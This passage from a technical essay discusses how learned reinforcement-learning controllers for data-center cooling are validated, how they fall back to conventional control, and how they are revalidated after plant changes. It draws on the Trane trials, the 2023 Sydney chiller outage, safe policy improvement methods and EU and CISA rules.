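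Queues went past the threshold, so a trigger has to be set well below the level that would cause harm. The fallback, the shortest-queue rule, can drain the queues only while requests arrive more slowly than the ten servers together can process them. It too would lose control, as the fouled chillers do at 1,800 kW, if enough servers failed or slowed down, which none of the experiments tested.

Later work has tried to intervene less. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) takes a finished controller and searches for situations in which a reference controller would do much better. It turns these situations into readable rules that leave most decisions unchanged and slightly correct the rest. The reference controller doesn't have to run during normal operation. But the rules come from failures found in the search, so a later change in the system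 could create failures they don't cover.

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) checks each proposed action for an electricity grid against line limits and then in a simulation. If an action fails either check, a conventional controller takes over. This is supposed to keep worst-case performance at current industry standards, but it can do so only if the conventional controller still meets them.

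### How a fallback goes out of date

The better the learned policy works, the less often anyone uses the fallback. If the policy never starts the oldest chiller, a failed starter motor can go unnoticed for months. Operators get less practice running the plant by hand. Engineers may also change the program that passes commands to the equipment, as they did several times during the Trane trials, and test the change only with the learned controller.

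The rules also keep thresholds chosen for an older load, so an operator who adds denser racks has to rewrite the rules even if the learned policy has already adapted.

The fallback may also be too slow for dense GPU racks. Phaidra says conventional control of liquid cooling responds three to five minutes after the load changes. A dense rack can warm by 20 °C within a minute of losing its coolant. A chiller that needs five minutes to start can't prevent that, so pumps already running on backup power have to keep the coolant moving. Cundall, an engineering consultancy, says liquid-cooled halls tend to have less thermal inertia relative to their heat load than air-cooled ones. It adds that conventional cooling calculations assume steady conditions, so they leave out the minutes after a power failure. Checking the fallback with such a calculation would confirm that it has enough capacity, but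 not that the cooling arrives in time.

A correct fallback can still engage too late. On September 30, 2026, some of Azure's network gateways could not fetch the settings they needed after an update. Each had a copy of its last working settings, which restored the connection once the gateway used it. But the gateways tried to fetch new settings for about 30 minutes before using the copy, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

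### The Sydney outage

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center site in Sydney. The voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC, and chillers for several buildings shut down. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not. Staff had to restart those by hand on the roofs, according to Microsoft's final review as quoted by Data Center Dynamics.

Two of the halls shared seven chillers, five running and two in reserve, and needed at least four of them running. Citing the preliminary review, iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that all five running chillers failed and only one of the reserves worked. The chillers hadn't restarted because their pumps never received the signal to run.

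The staff went from building to building. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the loop was so hot that a built-in protection against heat damage kept the chillers from starting. Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) reports that repeated restarts had still not worked at 11:15. At 11:34 the staff began shutting down the servers that were still on. With less heat entering the loop, the water cooled, and the chillers started at 12:12. The halls were back at normal temperatures by 13:30, but the heat had damaged some storage hardware.

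In terms of the Simplex design, the lockout temperature was the edge of the recoverable set. Restarting by hand was a valid fallback for the chillers that staff reached early, but it didn't work for the last five. Beyond that temperature, only cutting the load could bring the plant back. An operator who knows the lockout temperature can calculate how many minutes a hall has before reaching it, and shed load earlier if the restarts won't finish in time.

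Microsoft at first said the night team of three was too small and increased it to seven. The final review concluded that three people would have been enough if they had restarted the chillers serving the largest heat loads first. Microsoft adopted that order and changed the chiller management software to prevent the failed restarts. The fallback had therefore depended on the order in which staff walked across the roofs to restart the chillers, which no test of the control software alone would have covered.

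The outage involved conventional automation, and neither review attributes it to a learned controller. A conventional system also failed in Azure's UK South region, where Data Center Dynamics reports that several chilled-water pumps shut down for unknown reasons. Engineers put the cooling system in manual mode and reset the pumps, and the data center was unavailable for nearly 11 hours. These two incidents show that a fallback isn't safe simply because it is conventional, though they don't show how often conventional controls fail or whether learned ones would do better. Ron Davis of Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that he had been involved in a similar incident, in which the water quickly became too hot for the chillers to start.

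### Drills and their risks

John Booth, a consultant interviewed in the same article, calls for testing every system in simulated emergencies, including chiller failures and the procedure for recovering the chillers. Davis says a drill might have revealed that Sydney needed more staff. A drill also gives the operator current values for the monitor's calculation. If a chiller now takes six minutes to start instead of five, the switching threshold in the hall example should move to 12 °C.

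Switchback tests and holdouts also exercise the fallback on the days when it runs the plant. Those days show whether its rules work in ordinary conditions, but not whether they can take over a hall that is already warming, so operators still need separate drills. Testing on a cool day with few jobs is safest but least informative, because the plant never needs its full capacity. One compromise is to run a single chiller at full output while the others carry the remaining load and stand ready to take over.

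Testing protective equipment can also cause an outage. In September 2017, routine maintenance on a fire-suppression system at one of Microsoft's European data centers accidentally released the suppression gas. The air handlers shut down automatically, as they should in a fire, and customers had trouble reaching some services for nearly seven hours, as Fortune (2017) reports.

A standard reliability approximation can balance these risks. Suppose that hidden faults disable the fallback at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, that each drill finds and fixes them, and that drills take place every $\tau$ years. The fallback is then out of action for a fraction $\lambda\tau/2$ of the time on average. If the plant needs it $D$ times a year and each drill has a probability $p$ of causing an outage, the expected number of outages a year is about

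$$\frac{D\lambda\tau}{2} + \frac{p}{\tau}.$$

The table uses invented values, with one hidden fault every five years ($\lambda = 0.2$) and two real emergencies a year ($D = 2$).

| Drills | Fallback out of action | Average time between outages, $p = 0.1\%$ | Average time between outages, $p = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.2% of the time | 18 years | 1.9 years |
| Monthly | 0.8% | 35 years | 7 years |
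| Quarterly | 2.5% | 19 years | 11 years |
| Yearly | 10% | 5 years | 5 years |

If drills are safe, monthly testing is the best of these options. If drills are ten times as risky, quarterly testing is better. Yearly testing is a poor choice in both cases, even though it has the fewest drills that could go wrong. Real drills miss some faults, as the yearly rehearsals at DBS and Citibank did, so the benefit of testing is smaller than the formula implies.

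### The cost of needless reversions

A monitor that checks the plant every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year. If 0.1% of them gave a false alarm, and each alarm caused a separate reversion, the plant would revert about 105 times a year. With a two-hour dwell time, it would spend about 210 hours on the fallback. In the hypothetical plant where the policy saves 100 kWh an hour, the loss would be 21 MWh, or about $2,100 at $0.10 per kWh, which is only 2.4% of the policy's annual savings.

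The handovers themselves may be a bigger drawback. If each had a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, 105 a year would cause about one outage every ten years. They would also start and stop machines far more often than a monthly drill does.

False alarms can also spread a fault. On September 29, 2026, a surge of traffic in Sweden left parts of an Azure service unable to open new connections to its database, although the database itself was healthy. An automatic health check treated each affected instance of the service as broken and restarted it, which left the other instances with more traffic than they could handle. Microsoft attributes the length of the outage, nearly six hours, mainly to this check. Service began to recover when engineers stopped the check from depending on the database connection. A cooling plant could have a similar problem if the loss of one network link made all the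 halls revert to their fallbacks and start their chillers at the same time. Staggering the starts would limit the surge in electricity demand, but the delay would again use up headroom.

People may switch the protection off after false alarms. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to disable it. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also measured when pilots themselves would pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

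A cooling plant's monitor can't wait that long, because starting a chiller takes minutes. Its operator has to accept more needless reversions to miss fewer necessary ones, and can use data to choose the balance, as *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does for a power grid. It sets the uncertainty threshold for fallback so that a chosen share of known critical states held back from training scores above it. If the share is 95%, the monitor misses about 5% of such states. The number of needless reversions depends on how many ordinary states also score above the threshold. On a cooling plant, this calibration would go out of date. Once a condenser has fouled, a previously harmless load can become critical while the policy's uncertainty about it stays as low as before.

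## Revalidating a policy and returning it to control

Once the fallback is running the plant, the operator must decide how much of the old validation to repeat before the learned policy takes over again. Without any revalidation, the operator would return control to a policy that might still be wrong, but an energy comparison alone can take 64 days, so repeating every test after every change would leave the policy idle for much of the year.

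### When to test again

A policy is easiest to retest after a known event, such as recommissioning, condenser cleaning or a firmware update, because the operator knows what changed and when, and can switch to the fallback beforehand. But someone has to tell the engineers responsible for the policy about the event. At Meta's site, one setting in a training job's software can add heat without the chiller operators hearing of it. One remedy is to open a revalidation task automatically whenever someone files a work order for a machine, sensor or program that the policy depends on.

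The drift tests can reveal changes that nobody reported, but they detect them late and often don't identify the cause. The operator should find the cause before retraining the policy, because retraining on readings from a faulty thermometer would build the thermometer's errors into the policy.

Scheduled tests can catch changes that cause neither a report nor an alarm, such as lost capacity that matters only at peak load. The right interval depends on the margin. The hypothetical plant with two chillers could lose 10% of its capacity before falling short at its validated peak, and fouling removed 12% in a year. At a steady rate, the margin would last ten months, so a yearly test could come too late, while a quarterly test would show about three percentage points of further loss each time. One test should fall shortly before the hottest season.

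### Matching the tests to the change

At one of the Trane sites, the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the pipe sensor read 43 °F. The policy trained by Luo and colleagues learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the water within the limit. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same command would deliver water at 47 °F, 2 °F over the limit.

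This change is dangerous but takes little work to revalidate, because the chillers, pumps and load are the same as before. The operator can run one chiller, measure the new offset, correct the old records, refit the model and confirm that the policy now commands 45 °F. A few days should be enough. But a new chiller changes the list of possible actions, so the operator must repeat nearly the whole validation.

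The table proposes tests for six kinds of change, based on which part of the system each one alters.

| Change | Data and model | Tests before live control | Energy comparison with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated thermometer | Correct old readings, then refit | Compare with a second sensor and check the policy's new setpoints | Not needed |
| New control code or firmware | Usually no refit | Send each type of command and measure the response | Not needed if responses match the old ones |
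| New temperature limit | No refit | Check the headroom and whether any permitted action remains | Only if the policy's choices change greatly |
| Cleaned heat exchanger | Refit chiller performance | Check the loads at which chillers start and stop | Short, around those loads |
| Denser servers | Add the new loads to the training data | Test the fallback's capacity and speed at the new peak | Full, across the new loads |
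| New chiller | Rebuild the policy | All tests, including drills of the fallback | Full |

Recommissioning often combines several of these changes. If technicians recalibrate the sensors first and clean the condensers a week later, engineers can measure the two effects separately. If technicians do all the work on one day, engineers have to run every test that any of the changes requires, and may not be able to tell which change caused a bad result.

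### Repairing the data and refitting the model

Data repair comes first because a model fitted to wrong readings can pass every later test that uses the same readings. At the Trane sites, Luo and colleagues recalculated some bad values or inferred them from other measurements, and dropped the rest from the training set. They turned the faults from the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker. During live control, their software filled short gaps with recent readings. After a repair, software that fills gaps this way must not use readings from before the repair.

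Suppose a model has 300 days of data from before the change, with the 2 °F offset, and 10 days from after it, without the offset. If the model learns a single average offset, that average will be 1.94 °F, and the policy will keep setting the water temperature almost 2 °F too high. If engineers instead subtract 2 °F from the old chiller readings, all 310 days become usable.

Records from before a condenser was cleaned can't be corrected as simply, because the effect of fouling depends on load and weather. They can still show how the pumps and fans behave, but the chiller's efficiency has to be measured again. Until then, the model's own uncertainty estimate is not safe to rely on.

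### The model tests in the Trane trials

A refitted model can predict energy use accurately and still be useless for choosing settings. Suppose a plant's true energy use is

$$E = f(s) + c\,(a - a_0),$$

where $s$ is the load and weather, $a$ is a setpoint, and $c$ is the effect of changing it. If the rules always held the setpoint at $a_0$, the last term is zero in every record. Any value of $c$ then fits the data perfectly, including zero. Testing the model on further records from the same rules wouldn't help, because the setpoint is $a_0$ in those too. But a controller that compares settings depends entirely on $c$.

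This is why the early Trane models had low prediction error even though their predictions ignored the controller's actions. The team checked the models with unit tests, each of which started from a real moment in the plant's history and changed one setting. In one test, the chillers were set to 42 °F, and the model had to predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved by 0.5 °F in either direction.

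The expected responses came from cooling experts and from the records together. Experts knew, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. To find out how much, the team selected records with similar weather and load and compared the power used by one chiller and by two. They derived a few dozen relationships in this way, then generated so many tests from them automatically that nobody could read all the results. They combined the results into one score:

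$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\;\frac{|\hat\Delta_{d,r} - \Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}.$$

Here $\hat\Delta_{d,r}$ is the change the model predicts for relationship $r$ at data point $d$, $\Delta_{d,r}$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. For most relationships, $n_r$ was the standard deviation of the expected trend, but the team chose it by hand for energy because weather accounted for most of the variation. A lower score is better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team accepted some changes that improved the score but increased ordinary prediction error, such as using only 50 of the 176 available measurements and giving separate parts of the network different inputs.

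An average score can hide one serious error. If a model scores 0.1 on 29 relationships and 3 on one, its average is just under 0.2, slightly better than that of a model that scores 0.2 on all 30. Relationships that affect safety therefore need their own pass marks. It is also hard to judge from the trials how useful the score is, because Luo and colleagues had no time to run models with good and bad scores side by side on the plant.

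A repair can make the revalidation tests wrong, because their expected responses come from the plant's history. For example, a model correctly refitted to a chiller after cleaning might fail a test based on data from when the chiller was dirty. Engineers can update the tests by running short experiments while the fallback is in control, such as moving one setpoint by 0.5 °F and measuring the response.

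### From shadow control to the whole plant

A model that passes these tests can go into shadow control while the fallback runs the plant. Engineers can then check that the policy's commands are sensible and that a permitted command is always available. The Trane controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some combinations of constraints left no permitted action, and the controller then had to return control to the rules. Revising the constraints can easily cause this again.

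In the first live stage, the policy could control one machine within a narrow range. For example, it might move one chiller's chilled-water setpoint by up to 1 °F either side of the fallback's choice, in mild weather and with staff on duty. By comparison, the full range for chilled water at one Trane site was 40 to 52 °F. Commands that have to revert to the fallback together should also return to the policy together. This stage tests whether commands have their predicted effects and whether reversion works. It can't measure savings reliably, because neighboring equipment may take up the load.

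A month without violations is too little evidence for widening the policy's operating range. The case is stronger if predictions stayed accurate near the edge of the current range, measured headroom was at least what the fallback needs, and a practice reversion to the fallback from that edge succeeded. Loads and weather that haven't occurred since the change stay outside the range. A plant revalidated in March may therefore run on the learned policy for most hours and on the fallback for the first hot afternoons of July.

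After any reversion in the Trane trials, someone at Trane had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. This latched design lets someone investigate what went wrong, but the plant loses savings until the controller resumes. An operator could allow automatic return after a brief network failure, which is not evidence against the policy, and require a person's approval after a limit violation.

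### Accepting a policy only when its advantage is clear

The policy also has to be worth having. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, give a rule for replacing a known safe policy with a candidate. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the performance of policy $\pi$ in some future period, where higher is better. The candidate $\pi_c$ replaces the safe policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ only if

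$$\text{lower bound on } \rho(\pi_c) \;>\; \text{upper bound on } \rho(\pi_{\text{safe}}).$$

The safe policy also needs a bound because its future performance is uncertain. If each bound is wrong with probability at most $\alpha/2$, the chance of accepting a worse policy is at most $\alpha$. If the candidate fails the test, the safe policy stays in control. The method uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and another to test it, because the best of many candidates nearly always looks better than it is on the data used to choose it.

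In a switchback test, the operator can do the same with less data by putting one bound on the difference between the controllers. With 32 days on each controller, independent daily noise of 4% and $\alpha = 5\%$, the two separate bounds require a measured advantage of 2.8 percentage points. A single lower bound on the difference is above zero once the measured advantage exceeds 1.6 points. Separate bounds would need almost three times as many days to reach the same threshold.

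The rule puts the burden of proof on the learned policy, so a policy that really saves 1% may wait months to return to control. That delay is reasonable if the fallback works. But the rule gives no protection if the fallback has become unsafe, because it only compares the performance of the learned policy and the fallback, without checking either against a service limit.

### When the past no longer represents the future

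Suppose a policy's monthly advantage over the fallback has been 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 percentage points as a condenser fouled. The average is 2.5 points, and an ordinary 95% lower bound on it is about 1 point, so the rule would accept the policy. But if this trend continues, the policy will be 1 point worse than the fallback next month.

Chandak and colleagues address this by forecasting. They estimate how each policy would have performed in every past period, fit a smooth curve to those estimates, and extend it into the future. They estimate the forecast's uncertainty by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors many times and refitting the curve each time. They compared this method with one that assumes nothing changes, in a simulated system that recommends products to a user whose interests vary with the seasons. The target was to accept a worse policy at most 5% of the time.

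| Speed of change | Worse policy accepted, with forecasting | Worse policy accepted, assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The method that assumed no change did worst when change was slow. Fast change made its data so noisy that they rarely gave enough confidence to replace the safe policy, whereas under slow change the data looked reliable. This matters for cooling plants, where fouling is slow. When nothing changed, forecasting improved performance by 0.62 on the study's scale, compared with 0.85 for the simpler method. With slow change, forecasting improved it by 0.28 and the simpler method by 0.12.

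The guarantee is approximate when data is limited, and it rests on two assumptions that may not hold in a plant. The first is that performance changes smoothly. Chandak and colleagues give a sensor upgrade as an example of a sudden change that violates this assumption. Similarly, if technicians clean the condenser at the end of the sixth month, the forecast of −1 point is useless. The second assumption is that past actions don't influence the change, but a controller that constantly adjusts its fans can wear out their drives.

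Later work relaxes one assumption at a time:

- *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) covers jumps at known dates with stable conditions in between, and seeks confidence bounds that make use of the older data. This fits recommissioning, provided the plant is stable afterward.
- *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) lets past actions affect the change, but gives no confidence intervals. Users have to choose between that method and older ones whose intervals assume that nothing changes.
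- Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, argue that extending a fitted trend is badly biased. They instead estimate future performance from past periods that share a feature with it, such as the season, and use a fitted model for the remaining differences.

An operator could use the seasonal method to forecast this July from last July. The forecast would be wrong to the extent that the plant has since changed in ways the fitted model doesn't capture. Shimizu and colleagues tested the seasonal method on recommendation data, and Chandak and colleagues ran only simulations, so neither method has a track record on a cooling plant. Both methods also reweight logged decisions, which rarely works for continuous chiller control. An operator could apply the forecasting step to switchback results instead. After an unexpected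 jump, only new data can support the policy, and the fallback has to run the plant while engineers collect that data.

### Daily retraining and relearning

Some developers try to avoid long interruptions by having the controller adapt as the plant changes. With daily retraining, as in the Trane trials, each day adds about 300 records. After three months, one day's records make up roughly 1% of the data, so a model that weights all records equally needs weeks to adjust to a cleaned condenser. Dropping old records speeds this up, but the model may become less accurate in summer.

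*A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) proposed relearning a policy when its average reward keeps falling. New data first update a model of the building, and the policy then retrains offline against that model. The old policy stays in place during retraining, so engineers can check the new one before using it. The approach assumes that changes are far enough apart to leave time for retraining and checking.

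The controller relearned every week regardless of its reward, so their experiment didn't test the trigger. The controller set the temperature of the air supplied to a three-story university building, in a simulation learned from the building's records. Each week it trained on the latest three months and was then scored on the following week. Over 31 weeks it used 7.2% less heating energy than the existing rules, while a policy that never relearned used 54.9% more. The two policies' cooling savings were almost equal, at 12.6% and 12.8% respectively.

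Most of the gap came from cold weather. The fixed policy had last trained in a warmer season and kept the supply air too cool, so other equipment had to heat the building. When the weather turned cold on October 12, both policies did badly, and the relearning policy recovered only after its next update. A fixed policy trained on a full year might have done much better, so the result shows the danger of training on a narrow range of operating conditions more than the need for weekly updates.

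Retraining also uses engineers' time if each new policy needs tests. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, update a model when its recent losses justify the cost, while keeping to a fixed average budget. The method keeps a running debt $Q$:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + \lambda\,\pi_t - \bar\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of an update, $\bar\lambda$ is the budget per step, and $\pi_t$ is 1 if the model updates and 0 if not. The higher the debt, the larger the expected benefit must be. With a cost of 1 and a budget of 0.1 a week, an update made with no debt raises the threshold for the next one from 0.4 to 1.3, and the debt takes nine weeks to clear. The experiments used images and text, and Piaseczny and colleagues exclude cyclic drift, which rules out seasons unless the plant model already accounts for them. A budget like this could ration improvements in efficiency.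 For safety, the operator should revert at once, whatever the debt.

### DCoPilot and policies generated on demand

DCoPilot, the system by Li and colleagues, prepares for changes in advance. Its inputs are a description of the heat load, $\mu$, such as the number of servers, and the service limits, $\psi$. A neural network called a hypernetwork turns these into the weights of a second network, which controls the cooling:

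$$\theta = H(\mu, \psi), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Before the hypernetwork is trained, a large language model writes candidate reward functions meant to work across the whole range of loads and limits, and the system tests them at the extremes of that range. Reinforcement learning then produces a separate policy for each specification in a grid, such as five server counts combined with five temperature limits. Finally, the hypernetwork learns to imitate all of these policies. It can then immediately produce policy weights for a specification between the grid points.

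Li and colleagues simulated 40 days of operation, with new service limits on day 14 and new servers on day 28. They compared DCoPilot with a method that took ten days to train a new policy after each change. The old policy stayed in control during training, and the temperature was outside its limits by a daily average of up to 4 °C. With DCoPilot, that average stayed below 0.1 °C.

The comparison shows the danger of leaving an outdated policy in control, but an operator with a fallback controller could switch to that instead. In the same simulated room, a conventional feedback controller was outside the limits by only 0.05 °C on average across the range of specifications, compared with 0.01 °C for DCoPilot. Total electricity use was 1.75 times that of the servers alone with the feedback controller and 1.63 times with DCoPilot. Reverting to the feedback controller for ten days would therefore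 have used about 7% more electricity and avoided most of the overheating.

Retraining also doesn't have to cause a ten-day delay. The rival method had that delay because it learned while operating the simulated plant. DCoPilot's entire offline preparation for eight specifications took 37 minutes on one server, including eight minutes to train the eight policies. An operator who knows a month ahead that new servers are coming could train an ordinary policy in a digital twin and have it ready when they arrive. The hypernetwork's advantage is greatest for unexpected changes within the range it trained on.

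That range is DCoPilot's main limit. Li and colleagues state that DCoPilot only interpolates, can't handle a new plant layout, gives no worst-case guarantee, and depends on a twin that engineers keep recalibrating. The specification lists only server count and temperature limits, so if a condenser were fouled, DCoPilot would still generate a policy for a clean one. Each generated policy has also never run the plant. Engineers can test a sample of specifications between the grid points, but they would still need to run the shadow and narrow-control checks on a particular policy before relying on it.

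### Can a constantly retrained controller be validated?

There is a simple argument that a controller retrained every night can't be validated. A validation claim applies to a specific policy, and each retraining replaces that policy. A three-month trial therefore tests about 90 policies for a day each, which is too short to measure the savings from any of them. The trial also doesn't test the policy that runs the plant the day after it ends.

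Small losses can also accumulate. If the policy is updated nightly and each new version may use up to 0.1% more energy than the last, the total loss could reach 6% after 60 days, which is more than many learned policies save. If a nightly statistical test lets 5% of worse policies through, and every candidate is slightly worse, about 18 will pass in a year. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference as well as with the previous policy prevents this slow decline, and accepting fewer updates reduces the number of errors.

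Faulty sensors are a greater danger. If a thermometer drifts low by 0.01 °C a day, each night's data look almost the same as the previous night's, but after 100 days of retraining the plant is 1 °C warmer than the thermometer shows. Retraining should therefore stop when an independent check fails, such as the energy balance between the water and the servers.

Freezing a policy doesn't keep it validated, because the plant still changes. A frozen policy may get worse sooner than a retrained one, as the fixed policy did in the university building. Engineers can validate the retraining procedure instead of each policy it produces. The 9 and 13% savings in the Trane trials are evidence of this kind, because the trials measured what daily retraining achieved over three months. A claim that the procedure is valid has to specify the training program, the data checks, the tests every model must pass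 and the kinds of change that occurred in the trial. It doesn't extend to other kinds of change.

The second argument is convincing for energy savings, where one bad day costs little and the operator cares about the average over many policies. An average isn't enough for safety, because a single bad policy can overheat a hall. Protection against that has to come from parts that don't retrain, namely fixed limits on actions, a monitor with its own sensors and a tested fallback. It is fair to call a constantly retrained controller validated for a stated range of changes if it has these protections, but otherwise "validated" would mean only that earlier versions did well.

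### The EU AI Act

The question of when a changed system needs a new assessment also arises in European law. The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, a category that covers data center services. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Its preamble describes such components as directly protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers as an example.

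On that wording, a controller that only chooses efficient setpoints is probably not high-risk if separate equipment keeps temperatures safe, because it performs no safety function and its failure leads to a reversion. The answer is less clear if no independent equipment prevents a bad setpoint from damaging servers, since servers are property. A learned monitor that decides when to start emergency cooling would probably be high-risk, even if the same company sold it as part of an energy package.

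The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, may have made the exclusion of optimizers more explicit. According to ToolMint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026), the provisional deal in May clarified that AI which merely optimizes performance isn't automatically high-risk, but this is a secondhand account of a text that preceded the final one. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. An operator with a borderline system should check the final versions of both the amendment and the guidelines.

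If a controller is high-risk, the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider set out and documented in advance don't count. Nightly retraining could be exempt if the documents describe its limits and tests. Giving an energy optimizer the job of emergency protection would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

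Providers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's life to check that it still complies. If a system keeps learning, providers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its later inputs. The operator must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus moved the start of the duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

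### Guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers energy optimizers more clearly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on December 3, 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, which includes a learned controller for chillers, whether or not it has a safety function. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and creates no legal duty of its own.

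CISA lists process models that drift over time and ways to bypass safety processes among the risks of AI in such systems. The summary in New Zealand NCSC's *Joint Guidance* advises operators to test and evaluate AI models continuously, set up oversight and include AI in their incident response plans. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or interval. A cooling plant's incident response plan would have to specify who can switch the learned policy off, how to run the plant without it, and what evidence that person needs before switching it back on.
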